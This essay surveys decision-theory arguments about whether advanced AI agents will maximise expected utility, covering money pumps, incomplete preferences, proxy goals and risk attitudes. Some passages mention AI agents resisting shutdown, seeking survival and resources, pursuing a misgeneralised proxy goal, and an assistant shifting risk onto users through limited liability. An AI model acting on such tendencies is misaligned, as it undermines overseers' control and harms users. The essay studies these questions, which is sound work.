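The policy needed one correction. Suppose the agent turns down 50 northern parts for a lottery over deliveries to the north, and the lottery yields only 10. A trader then offers 49 parts for the 10. The original policy forbids this trade, because 49 parts are worse than the 50 the agent turned down. When a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley limited the policy to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down. The agent can now take the 49 parts. It still ends up with fewer parts than it could have had, but because the lottery went badly.

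A second kind of pump is harder to avoid with a policy that considers only past choices. In a single-sweetening pump, the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that agents with preferential gaps should trade only for something they prefer. Thornley notes that an agent following this rule refuses the first trade and keeps A when it could have had A+. An agent that checks only what it has already turned down might make the same mistake, since it has turned down nothing before the first trade. It can avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans at the start and rejecting any plan whose result it ranks below another plan's result. It can then trade twice without ever choosing something it disprefers.

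Gustafsson's reply starts from decision-tree separability. When the agent in the single-souring pump chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available, so choosing A− can't be irrational. Yet the two trades together are irrational, and Gustafsson assumes that an irrational sequence must include at least one irrational choice, so the first trade must be the mistake. He concludes that an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A−, and uses this requirement to build a pump that forces the agent into a loss.

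This reply may work as an argument about rationality, but the coherence argument is a prediction about how advanced agents will behave. To support that prediction, the reply would also have to claim that these agents will in fact ignore options they have turned down, and they have an obvious reason not to. Gustafsson's requirement is questionable even as a claim about rationality, because the agent must avoid a situation in which it might choose badly, even though nothing would prevent it from choosing well there.

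### Does the escape amount to having complete preferences?

Another reply is that the agent does escape the money pump, but by acting as if its preferences were complete. One commenter argues that if an agent stays consistent with its past choices, its behaviour will, after enough choices, look like that of an agent that ranks every option.

Thornley partly agrees. Suppose the parts agent has chosen 50 northern parts over 50 southern ones. From then on, it will not give up its northern parts for 49 southern ones. But it could still choose either 50 northern parts or 51 southern ones, and may still choose either if we make one option slightly better or worse. A wide enough range of past choices would settle every comparison, but that might take a very long time or never happen.

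The forum post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's side with theorems, against an argument by Wentworth and David Lorell that agents with preferential gaps pursue strictly dominated strategies. A commenter on the post objects that its proposal merely completes the agent's preferences at the very beginning instead of gradually. The objection is partly right, because an agent that commits to one plan has settled what it will do at every later choice, but only for the choices in that plan. If it faces the same factories again next week, it can adopt a different plan, while an agent with a strict preference for the north could not.

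Another commenter suggests that the dispute is smaller than it looks, because we can describe the agent as drawing a utility function at random before each game and then maximising it. The agent strictly prefers A to B if every function in the draw ranks A higher, and has a gap if the functions disagree. Thornley thinks this is roughly right and resembles a known theorem. If so, avoiding dominated strategies may require an agent to act like some expected-utility maximiser within any one game, but it would not require the agent to maximise the same utility function in every game.

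To follow the escape policy, the agent has to remember which options it has turned down and check new offers against them, and a commenter suggests that the agent might put that memory to better use. Another points out that working out a complete ranking also takes a lot of resources. Neither gives figures, and which approach takes more resources presumably depends on how many options an agent faces and how often they return.

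Money pumps therefore give a capable agent a good reason to plan ahead or remember what it has given up, but not to fill in its preferential gaps. Some AI safety researchers want to build agents with such gaps so that the agents will not resist being switched off.

### Transitivity

The money pump for cyclic preferences does not by itself show that an agent's preferences must be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C can violate transitivity without having cyclic preferences, if it is indifferent between A and C or has a preferential gap between them.

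If the agent is indifferent between A and C, we can turn its preferences into a cycle. Let A− be A with a fee small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Because of the fee, the agent prefers C to A−. It then prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−, which makes it vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, it may not prefer C to A−, in which case there is no cycle to exploit. The money pump for transitivity therefore relies on completeness, as Gustafsson acknowledges. His arguments for independence and continuity rely on it too.

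A commenter tried to construct a money pump for the remaining case. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it picks C, it can pay a penny to move to B and another to move from B to A, which leaves it with A but two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. Thornley replies that an agent with foresight would see that picking C means getting A for two pennies, and would pick A immediately.

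The commenter then changed the case so that choosing A at the start also costs a penny. The agent still chooses A, since one penny is less than two. Yet if the later trades were not available, it would sometimes take C for free. It therefore pays a penny to avoid having more options. Thornley is inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but notes that the agent does not end up with anything it ranks below another available option.

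Thornley also concedes that advanced agents may not know their future trades in advance. The commenter's original pump works against agents that lack this knowledge, so there may be some reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. The case against cyclic preferences is stronger, because the Upfront Money Pump works even against agents with perfect foresight, unless they are willing to act against their preferences. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences also depends on strict preferences being transitive. An agent with preferential gaps therefore has reason to avoid cycles, even if it has no reason to make its preferences complete.

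### Independence

Yudkowsky's money pump for independence uses a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second implies that 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), the reverse of the first inequality. Many participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment departed from independence in the same way.

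The pump uses a coin and a switch that starts at A. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1 million when the switch is at A and a 90% chance of $5 million when it is at B. Before the toss, the agent is therefore choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. It prefers the second, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers the certain $1 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It has then paid two pennies for the same $1 million it would have received by leaving the switch alone.

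This version also fails against an agent with foresight, because an agent that knows it will move the switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. But we can fix the pump by starting with the switch at B and offering, before the toss, to lock it there for a penny. The agent knows that if it refuses and the coin lands tails, it will move the switch to A. Refusing therefore gives it a 50% chance of $1 million, while paying gives it a 45% chance of $5 million, less a penny. It pays, although it could have had the same chance for free by leaving the switch unlocked and not moving it.

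This is a strong argument against an agent that reverses its preference and always chooses by looking only at what lies ahead. A resolute agent can escape the pump by leaving the switch at B after tails, but it then gives up a certain $1 million that it would prefer at that point. An agent can also violate independence without reversing its preference, for example by preferring the certain $1 million in the first pair and having a preferential gap in the second. Such an agent need not pay for the lock, so this pump also depends on completeness.

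Some people want to keep the Allais preferences because they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that someone can care about this feeling, but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a large chance of another $4 million. An AI agent may have no such feeling to protect. But money pumps don't settle whether an agent that cares only about some objective should have preferences between lotteries that satisfy independence, because they measure losses by the agent's own preferences.

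### Continuity

Gustafsson does not claim to have a true money pump for continuity, and *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) explains what is missing. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but always chooses B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If the agent also prefers A−, which is A minus a penny, to B, then it must prefer A− to any gamble between A and C. It will therefore pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or one in a trillion.

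Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the agent pays a fixed price for a benefit that we can make as small as we like. But the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, because it gets something for its penny each time. If C is terrible enough, the price may seem fair.

An advanced AI might have preferences like these. Bales imagines one that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so would accept a finite loss to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could promise the agent an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the agent would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more for the same end, so it need not be easy to exploit.

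Continuity has the least support from money pumps of the four axioms. Losing it matters less than losing completeness, because decision theorists have formal models of agents that satisfy every axiom except continuity. Bales suggests that we could use one of these models, or keep continuity as an assumption that simplifies prediction.

### Will advanced agents avoid exploitation?

Bales is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness. He suspects that it succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, without asking how it makes its decisions. But he still rejects the coherence argument. Besides the gap at continuity, he disputes the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and he denies that we would learn much from knowing that such an AI maximises expected utility.

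The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and an agent that throws away money is less competent than it could be. Bales accepts that this creates some pressure but doubts that it is strong enough to remove every violation of the axioms. He points to company boards that decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member's preferences may be transitive. Boards face intense competition, yet they still decide by majority vote. Bales offers the comparison only as a suggestion, and it may show merely that few people try to pump money out of boards.

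That possibility supports his next point, that being open to exploitation does an agent no harm unless someone exploits it. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have something to trade. An exploiter who fails to find a cycle can use other methods, which can work even against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Fraudsters rely on false information, and skilled investors profit from people who know less than they do.

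Removing every violation would also take effort that developers could put into other improvements, such as the agent's knowledge of the stock market. Exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in enough detail, although the agent may be able to approximate it. An agent with cyclic preferences may even have a reason to keep them. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is helping to train a successor. If the successor has the transitive ranking A, B, C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers a change for the worse because it prefers C to A.

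Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to money pumps probably outweigh the benefits. He measures neither, and the balance could shift if AI agents come to trade mostly with other AI agents that can read their code. His argument still allows a weaker prediction, that developers' efforts will tend to push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations that it often encounters and where exploitation is a serious risk. How far training will push it in that direction is partly an empirical question.

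If we place no limits on its utility function, even a perfect maximiser could behave in any way, like the twitching robot. Bales therefore thinks a useful prediction must include a claim about which utility functions advanced AI is likely to have. We might learn this by studying current training methods, or argue that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. If an agent gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, we can predict that it will want to survive and gain resources, because both help it win more games. That prediction depends mostly on what the agent wants, and Bales suggests that finding out what goals advanced AI will have may sometimes matter more than showing that it maximises expected utility exactly.

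## Should an agent's choices be judged by its preferences or by its objective?

A money pump measures an agent's losses by the agent's own preferences. If those preferences can differ from the agent's objective, this may be the wrong measure. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that it is, and that the usual case for the axioms rests on confusing two measures.

Instrumental rationality concerns means to ends. Most decision theorists take the ends to be the agent's preferences between the options themselves, so an agent chooses well if it prefers no other option to the one it gets. Thoma proposes that we instead judge choices by the agent's more basic desires, which are usually for simple things, such as more money or a shorter journey to work. An artificial agent's objective plays the role of these desires.

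The choice of standard affects how we can answer someone who asks why they should be consistent. If the axioms follow from instrumental rationality, we can say that being consistent is the best way for them to get what they want. If not, the axioms may reflect only a liking for tidiness.

### What preferences leave unexplained

Thoma describes a renter who is choosing between three apartments at the same rent:

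| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. She could have A for nothing, but she takes B instead, swaps B for C, and then pays $25 to swap C for A.

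She seems to have made a mistake, but her preferences alone don't explain it. She ranks "A minus $25" above C but below both A and B. She ranks C above B but below both A and "A minus $25". Each option is therefore better than one alternative and worse than two by her preferences, so a rule that considers only those preferences can't permit her to end up with C but not with "A minus $25". Her desires do explain the mistake, because she wants money and gave up $25 without getting more space, a better view or a shorter commute than A already offered.

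Gustafsson and others argue more simply that cyclic preferences are irrational because whatever the agent picks, it prefers something else. Thoma replies that "never pick an option when you prefer another" is a sensible rule only for agents that have a top-ranked option. Other agents need a different rule. Under one candidate, from Thomas Schwartz, the agent may pick any option in a group if it prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside, and no smaller group within it has the same property. This rule lets the renter take A, B or C, and excludes a tiny, windowless apartment with a two-hour commute. But it also lets her pay the $25, which Thoma takes as further evidence that preferences are the wrong standard.

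Thoma also argues that we form preferences between whole outcomes by weighing our desires, and that we can do this badly. Suppose someone cares most about healthy food and so prefers the cafeteria's salad to its pasta. If she still prefers the salad on a day when it is a sausage salad, she has made a mistake about how to get what she wants. A theory that treats her preferences as the final standard can't describe this as a mistake.

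### Why the axioms bind only some agents

Thoma uses desires to explain what is wrong with being money-pumped. A series of choices is irrational if it leaves the agent with less of something it desires and no compensating gain, provided the agent could have avoided this by steps its desires supported. The renter violates this principle. She could have complied either by adopting a transitive ranking and following it or by keeping her cyclic preferences and refusing the last trade.

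Refusing that trade is an error if she is judged by her preferences, because she prefers "A minus $25" to C, but it need not be an error if she is judged by her desires. Some reasonable ways of weighing space against a view and a commute put C first, so her desires support staying in C even though her current preferences do not. By the same reasoning, the resolute agent that keeps its rail contract in Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump need not be making an error, provided that its desires support either contract.

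On the behavioural view of preference, nobody can choose against a preference between two options, so the renter's refusal shows that her disposition to choose changed for one occasion, and she can return to her cyclic preferences afterwards. An agent with transitive preferences can still lose money if those preferences keep changing. If the renter ranks C above B and B above A during the first two choices, but ranks A above C by the third, she loses $25 even though her ranking was transitive at every moment.

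An agent can therefore avoid the loss by having transitive and stable preferences, or by having cyclic preferences that change at the right time. The only thing Thoma finds that decides between these strategies is a further desire for choice dispositions that stay the same over time and across situations. An agent with this desire has a reason to adopt a transitive ranking and keep it. If it also wants its choices to be unaffected by options it doesn't take, it has a reason to follow that ranking when it faces more than two options. Thoma thinks such desires are common, but instrumental rationality can't require them, because it sets no standards for what agents should want.

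Stable preferences have practical advantages too. A fixed transitive ranking protects an agent that doesn't know what trades are coming or forgets what it has turned down. Thoma sets these advantages aside because her argument concerns agents that are certain about their future choices. But the advantages give a real agent with a poor memory some reason to be consistent, whether or not it values consistency.

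Stability also has a drawback, which Thoma illustrates with a puzzle from Warren Quinn. A device with 1,000 settings gives its wearer electric shocks. Each step up earns her $10,000 and feels no different from the one before, but the last setting is agonising. She might sensibly decide to stop at setting 300. But if she makes this a stable preference, she must also refuse to go from 300 to 301 on a later day when that is the only step on offer, even though it would earn her $10,000 for no noticeable extra pain.

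Thoma's argument extends to the independence axiom. The economist Peter Hammond defended independence with two principles about choices made in stages. Under the first, the agent takes, at each stage, the lottery it prefers among those still open. Under the second, it chooses so that the whole series gives it the lottery it preferred at the start. An agent with the Allais preferences can't always follow both. Thoma replies that the principles assume different standards. The first relies on the agent's preferences between the lotteries still open, and the second on its preferences between the original lotteries, including risks that have already passed. Neither standard supports both principles, so the agent's inability to follow both isn't a failure by either standard. If we judge by desires, a sure loss is still a failure, but the agent can avoid it by acting against a preference or changing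 one temporarily.

The weakest point in Thoma's argument is the principle about series of choices. In a later reply to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, Thoma acknowledges that judging a whole series directly departs from the common view that rationality constrains an agent only at each moment. John Broome's version of the Abraham story shows why someone might hold that view. Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving his son, so he may reasonably do either. He sets out to sacrifice his son, then turns back halfway up the mountain. Each choice was permissible, yet he has lost his son's trust for nothing. People who don't find Abraham irrational will doubt the principle. Without it, the money pump gives even agents who dislike losses no reason to have transitive preferences.

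### An agent that files documents

The two standards are easier to tell apart when the objective is simple. Suppose an agent has an hour to file 60 documents, at a minute each. Its objective is to put every document in the right client's folder, and the folders' colours mean nothing.

One such agent always picks the right client's folder, but it prefers green folders to red, blue to green, and red to blue. During the hour, it gets 12 offers to swap a folder for an identical one in the next colour, and it accepts them all. Every three swaps, it returns to the colour it started with. If swaps take no time, it still files all 60 documents correctly. If each swap takes a minute, it files only 48. With only 40 documents to file, it would finish even with the slow swaps, because it would have time to spare.

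A different agent prefers to put each document in a blue folder, regardless of which client the folder belongs to. The only blue folder on the desk belongs to a client who has no documents that day, so the agent misfiles every document. Its preferences still satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function equal to the number of documents in blue folders, and it never pays to end up back where it started.

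| | Objective fully served | Objective not fully served |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences | Prefers the right client's folder: 60 correct | Prefers blue folders: 0 correct |
| Cyclic preferences over colour | Swaps take no time: 60 correct | Each swap takes a minute: 48 correct |

Coherence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for serving the objective. Even when swaps are slow, the cyclic agent could keep its preferences and serve the objective by refusing every swap until it has filed the last document. The blue-folder agent's preferences are already perfectly consistent, but they don't match its objective, so trying to make them more consistent would not help.

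### Do preferences already include everything the agent cares about?

Defenders of the orthodox view can reply that these agents' choices of colour do not reveal their preferences in the relevant sense. For Hausman, a preference takes into account everything the agent considers relevant, and James Joyce similarly describes preferences as all-things-considered judgements of desirability. If the second agent cares only about correct filing, then on this view it picks the blue folder through habit or error, without preferring it. An agent that acted on its real preferences would file correctly, and the two standards would not conflict.

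This reply closes the gap by definition, but an observer still needs to know whether the preferences an agent displays are preferences in this sense. Before researchers treat a utility function fitted to a system's choices as its total evaluation, they need a separate argument that the system considered everything it cares about and weighed it correctly.

The definition doesn't guarantee coherence either. The renter considered size, view and commute in every comparison, and her preferences still formed a cycle. An agent may also have no total evaluation until someone asks for one. In *The locality and globality of instrumental rationality*, Kim (2014) cites research suggesting that people often construct their preferences for the problem at hand. Kim argues that this seriously challenges the demand for coherence across all of an agent's preferences.

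But the reply is right that we should not assume an agent's real objective is whatever seems sensible to us. A proxy is an easily recognised feature that stands in for something harder to judge, as a blue cover might stand in for the right folder. *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality* argues that even an ideally rational agent may care about a proxy instead of what it stands for. If the second agent really wants documents in blue folders for their own sake, it serves its objective perfectly. Its designers still have a complaint, but they can't accuse it of choosing poor means to its ends.

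### Expected goodness instead of expected utility

Thoma replaces preferences with desires. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, proposes a larger change. He accepts that rational choice maximises some expected value, but argues that this value is a kind of goodness, not utility, which he understands as a measure of preference. He concludes this by asking what a preference could be if it has to satisfy the axioms.

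If preferring something means liking it more, preferences need not form a consistent ranking. We can like someone's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without being irrational. If preferring means choosing, preferences can depend on what else is available. Suppose a person has a preferential gap between a career in the army and one in the church, and regards both as eligible. If a second army career that pays $500 more becomes available, the original army career is no longer eligible but the church still is, so she now "prefers" the church to the original army career. No utility function that stays fixed across the two situations can represent this.

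The remaining possibility is that preferring A to B means believing that A is better. An agent that is uncertain which option is better can choose badly by acting on this belief. Suppose the filing agent is 60% confident that a letter belongs to a certain client. If it is right, filing the letter under that client is 1 unit better than leaving it for a person to check. If it is wrong, filing the letter there discloses another client's secrets, which is 100 units worse than leaving it. The agent believes that filing is probably better, but the expected difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4, so it should leave the letter.

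Wedgwood concludes that preferences will reliably satisfy the coherence axioms only if preferring A to B means expecting more goodness from A. In that case, the agent's expectations of goodness are enough to explain its choices, and preferences and utility are redundant. Similarly, we would not need a theory of preference to explain an agent that maximised its expected income.

It is hard to say what kind of goodness this is. Wedgwood notes that with any ordinary good, it seems rational to take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. He therefore introduces a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", that fits the theory of rational choice. It may give only a partial ranking of the options, and it can change with the options available, as in the choice of careers. He leaves a full account of it for later work. Until we have one, his view faces a problem like that of the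 orthodox reply. If choiceworthiness is whatever rational agents maximise in expectation, the claim that they maximise it is not very informative.

Even without a solution to this problem, his criticism of preference shows that someone who defends the axioms has to say which mental state the axioms apply to and why that state should have authority over choice.

### Three standards for a machine

Most people know roughly what they want, even if they weigh their goals badly. It is less clear which goals we should use to judge an AI agent's choices. We could use the reward function that shaped it, a goal represented inside it, or its designer's objective.

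Suppose the designer of a filing system wants each letter filed where staff will look for it. During training, an automatic checker gives the system one point for placing a letter in the folder of the first client named in the letter. Most of the folders that earn points happen to be blue, and the system comes to represent and pursue the goal of putting letters in blue folders. After training, it receives a letter from Smith about Jones's account. Staff will look for the letter under Jones, but the only blue folder is Khan's.

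| Standard | What counts as success | Best folder for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The folder of the first client named | Smith's |
| Goal inside the system | A blue folder | Khan's |
| Designer's objective | Where staff will look | Jones's |

If the system knows all these facts and uses Khan's folder, it acts rationally by its own goal and irrationally by the other two standards. If it wrongly believes that Jones's folder is blue, it may file the letter correctly for a reason unrelated to the designer's objective. We have to specify both the standard and the system's beliefs before we can call its choice rational.

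The reward function is the right standard for judging how well training has achieved its goal. Researchers who compare two learning methods want to know which one produces a policy with more expected reward. But a low score shows that the system has chosen badly only if the system is trying to get reward. Whether trained agents try to get reward is an empirical question. The checker that assigns the reward may no longer be running after training.

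A goal inside the system is the closest counterpart to Thoma's desires. We should use it as the standard if we want to judge whether the system reasons well from ends to means, or to predict what it will do in a new office. To do so, we need evidence that the goal exists and guides the system's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's results show that we can't get this evidence from behaviour alone without assuming something about how competent the system is. An engineer might do better by finding the part of the system that seems to represent blue folders, altering it to represent red ones, and checking whether the system's choices change to match in many situations. Some systems may have several conflicting goals or none, and then we can't clearly judge their choices by this standard.

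The designer's objective is the natural standard for people deciding whether to use the system. They want letters in the right place, and a system that pursues blue folders is no use to them, however logically it does so. But failing by this standard doesn't make the system irrational, any more than running slow makes a clock irrational. Calling the system irrational would make sense if it had adopted the designer's objective as its own. On Wedgwood's view, even that would not settle what the system should do, because the designer's objective might be bad, such as hiding evidence of fraud.

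The choice of standard also affects who has a reason to want coherence. On Thoma's account, an agent with no desire for stable dispositions may have no reason to acquire them. Its designer may still have a reason to give it stable preferences, because they make tests a better guide to its later behaviour. An auditor who tests the filing system on 1,000 letters, for instance, learns more about how it will behave later if its choices don't vary with the order of the letters or the colours on the desk.

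## If the objective is known, must the agent maximise its expected value?

Suppose we have settled which objective an agent should serve and how well each outcome serves it. For the parts agent, every delivered part counts the same. The reliable route always delivers 50 parts. The risky route delivers more than that on average, but on any one trip it delivers either 120 or none. To conclude that the agent should take the risky route, we must also assume that an option is exactly as good as its average result.

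The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply this premise, because it implies only that a coherent agent maximises the average of some utility function, which could be the square root of the number of parts. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that the standard approach to designing AI agents is nonetheless to write a function that scores how well each outcome meets the agent's goals, then program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a sure score and any gamble with the same average score.

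Thoma doubts that risk neutrality is always required. In her example, a rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second but would otherwise save nobody. If all lives count equally, the gamble saves more people on average (1.5 rather than 1), so a risk-neutral centre would take it. It would do so even if the chance of saving three people were only 34%. But Thoma expects that many people would choose to save the one person for certain, even with time to deliberate, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral.

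### Curved utility and caution about risk

An agent might refuse a gamble because additional units of a good are worth less to it than earlier ones. If a factory can use only 60 parts, a delivery of 120 is worth little more than a delivery of 60, so the utility function flattens above 60. This flattening reflects the value of the parts and would hold even if every delivery were certain.

But an agent might also value every part equally and still dislike the possibility of delivering none. Its caution is then about the gamble as a whole. *Risk and Tradeoffs* (Buchak 2012) argues that expected-utility theory doesn't allow an agent to care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst possible outcome.

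Whether the theory rules out this caution depends partly on what utility means. If utility measures how well an outcome serves the objective, an agent that values all lives equally must be risk-neutral about lives. If utility only summarises preferences, each additional life can add less utility even though every life has the same value, so the theory permits some caution. Under either definition, however, no utility function of money fits the choices in the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais described in 1953.

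### The Allais choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the choices as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Many of them also prefer C to D. They may well win nothing either way, so a slightly higher risk seems worth taking for a larger prize.

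Tickets 35–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. The independence axiom implies that these tickets should not affect either choice. Without them, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

As in the version used for the money pump, the two preferences require opposite inequalities between the utilities, so no utility function fits both.

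The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: reject expected-utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. The philosopher John Broome suggests redescribing them. If winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure $2,400, then the $0 in lottery A is a different outcome from the $0 in lottery C, and the contradiction disappears. But we can redescribe outcomes to excuse almost any violation of the axioms, as with the twitching robot, and doing so helps little when an agent's objective depends only on the number of parts.

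### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Buchak chooses to reject the theory. As Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, explains, she accepts that maximising expected utility is enough to make an agent's preferences rational but denies that it is necessary. Her alternative is called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is

value = worse + r(p) × (better − worse)

where "worse" and "better" are the utilities of the two outcomes and p is the probability of the better one. The agent is sure of getting at least the worse outcome. The risk function r determines how much weight it gives to the chance of improving on that. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

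Suppose that utility equals the number of parts. The reliable route is worth 50 whatever the risk function, because its result is certain. The value of the risky route depends on r:

| Risk function | Value of an even chance of 0 or 120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 0 + 0.5 × 120 = 60 | Risky |
| r(p) = p² | 0 + 0.25 × 120 = 30 | Reliable |
| r(p) = √p | 0 + 0.71 × 120 ≈ 85 | Risky |

The risk function r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) uses r(p) = √p as an example of a risk-seeking function. An agent with r(p) = p² is cautious, even though it values the 120th part as much as the first.

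Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* describes how the rule extends to more outcomes. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose that utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.2, which makes the agent only slightly cautious. Lottery A is then worth about 2,398, less than the 2,400 of lottery B. Lottery C is worth about 661 and lottery D about 658, so the agent makes both of the common Allais choices. With the more cautious r(p) = p², the agent no longer makes both, because it prefers D to C, by about 277 to 272.

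Buchak defends the rule as a form of means-ends reasoning. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) summarises her argument that improving any possible outcome of a gamble must count in its favour, but not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. Because r always rises, the rule never favours a stochastically dominated option, meaning one for which some alternative gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, the cautious parts agent would never prefer an even chance of 0 or 110 parts to an even chance of 0 or 120.

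But the rule can make an agent averse to tossing a coin between two options it likes equally. With r(p) = p², the agent is indifferent between a sure 30 parts and the risky route. A coin toss between them gives a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 30 and a 25% chance of 120. The rule values the toss at 0.75² × 30 + 0.25² × 90 = 22.5, less than the 30 it assigns to each option. Bottomley and Williamson proposed another alternative to expected utility in 2024 that avoids this result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

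Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that Buchak's rule works well only for simplified problems. They say the rule should apply to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about, but the prizes in the Allais choices leave most of this out. When they fill in the details in one natural way, they find that Buchak's own model is risk-seeking.

Suppose the parts agent's reliable route yields 50 parts only on average, because an even chance of damage in transit leaves either 0 or 100 usable parts. A risk-neutral agent still values the route at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values it at only 25, so it switches to the risky route, which it values at 30. To use the risk-weighted rule safely, a designer therefore has to describe each outcome in full, whereas averages are enough for a risk-neutral agent.

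### The long-run argument

Buchak's *Decision Theory* sets out a traditional argument for maximising expected value, which is that it does better if the choice is repeated. Over many independent trials, the average result of a gamble approaches its expected value. If the parts agent makes 100 trips, the reliable route delivers 5,000 parts and the risky route delivers 6,000 on average. The risky route delivers fewer than 5,000 only if it succeeds 41 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 4%. Over 1,000 trips, the chance that it delivers fewer parts than the reliable route is less than one in a million.

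This argument has little bearing on an agent that makes only one trip. Even an agent that makes many trips can't rely on it if the trips succeed or fail together. For example, if 100 shipments all cross the same weak bridge on the same day, the agent is in effect taking one large gamble.

The argument also assumes that the agent can keep going after a loss. Buchak notes that someone shouldn't stake her last dollar on an even chance of $2 if losing would leave her unable to eat.

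Repetition can even be a reason to refuse a gamble with a positive expected return, if gains multiply instead of adding. Suppose an investor starts with $1,000 and repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads raises her wealth by 80% and tails halves it, so each toss raises her expected wealth by 15%. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so after 50 heads and 50 tails she has about $5. Her expected wealth after 100 tosses is over $1 billion because of a few extremely lucky sequences, but her chance of ending with more than $1,000 is only about 18%.

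Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, she should refuse, because logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and the average change in the logarithm is negative. If her objective is the average number of dollars, she can still reply that the lucky sequences justify accepting the gamble. Long-run results don't prove her wrong, but she can no longer appeal to them, because repeating the gamble makes her more likely to end up poorer.

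### Agents that can run out of resources

The possibility of ruin can also change how an agent behaves when its designer has specified no attitude to risk. Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* using a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In the survival version, the agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and the task ends if the budget reaches zero.

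The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, called the horizon. It can't lose more than its remaining budget, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond that amount. Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, and it encourages the agent to take risks. But the agent also loses all its future rewards if its budget runs out, which encourages caution.

Their main example is an AI assistant that tracks a user's satisfaction. It expects the user to leave if the running total falls to zero. Suppose that the total is now 10 and one round remains:

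| Reply | Change in satisfaction | Full average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for a user who bears the full loss, but the assistant gives the very detailed one because it counts a loss of 100 as only 10.

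Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and horizon. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to choose the action most likely to let it continue, even if that earns less. With a small budget and few rounds left, it takes risks. The assistant therefore asks cautious questions when it has little of the user's trust and a long conversation ahead.

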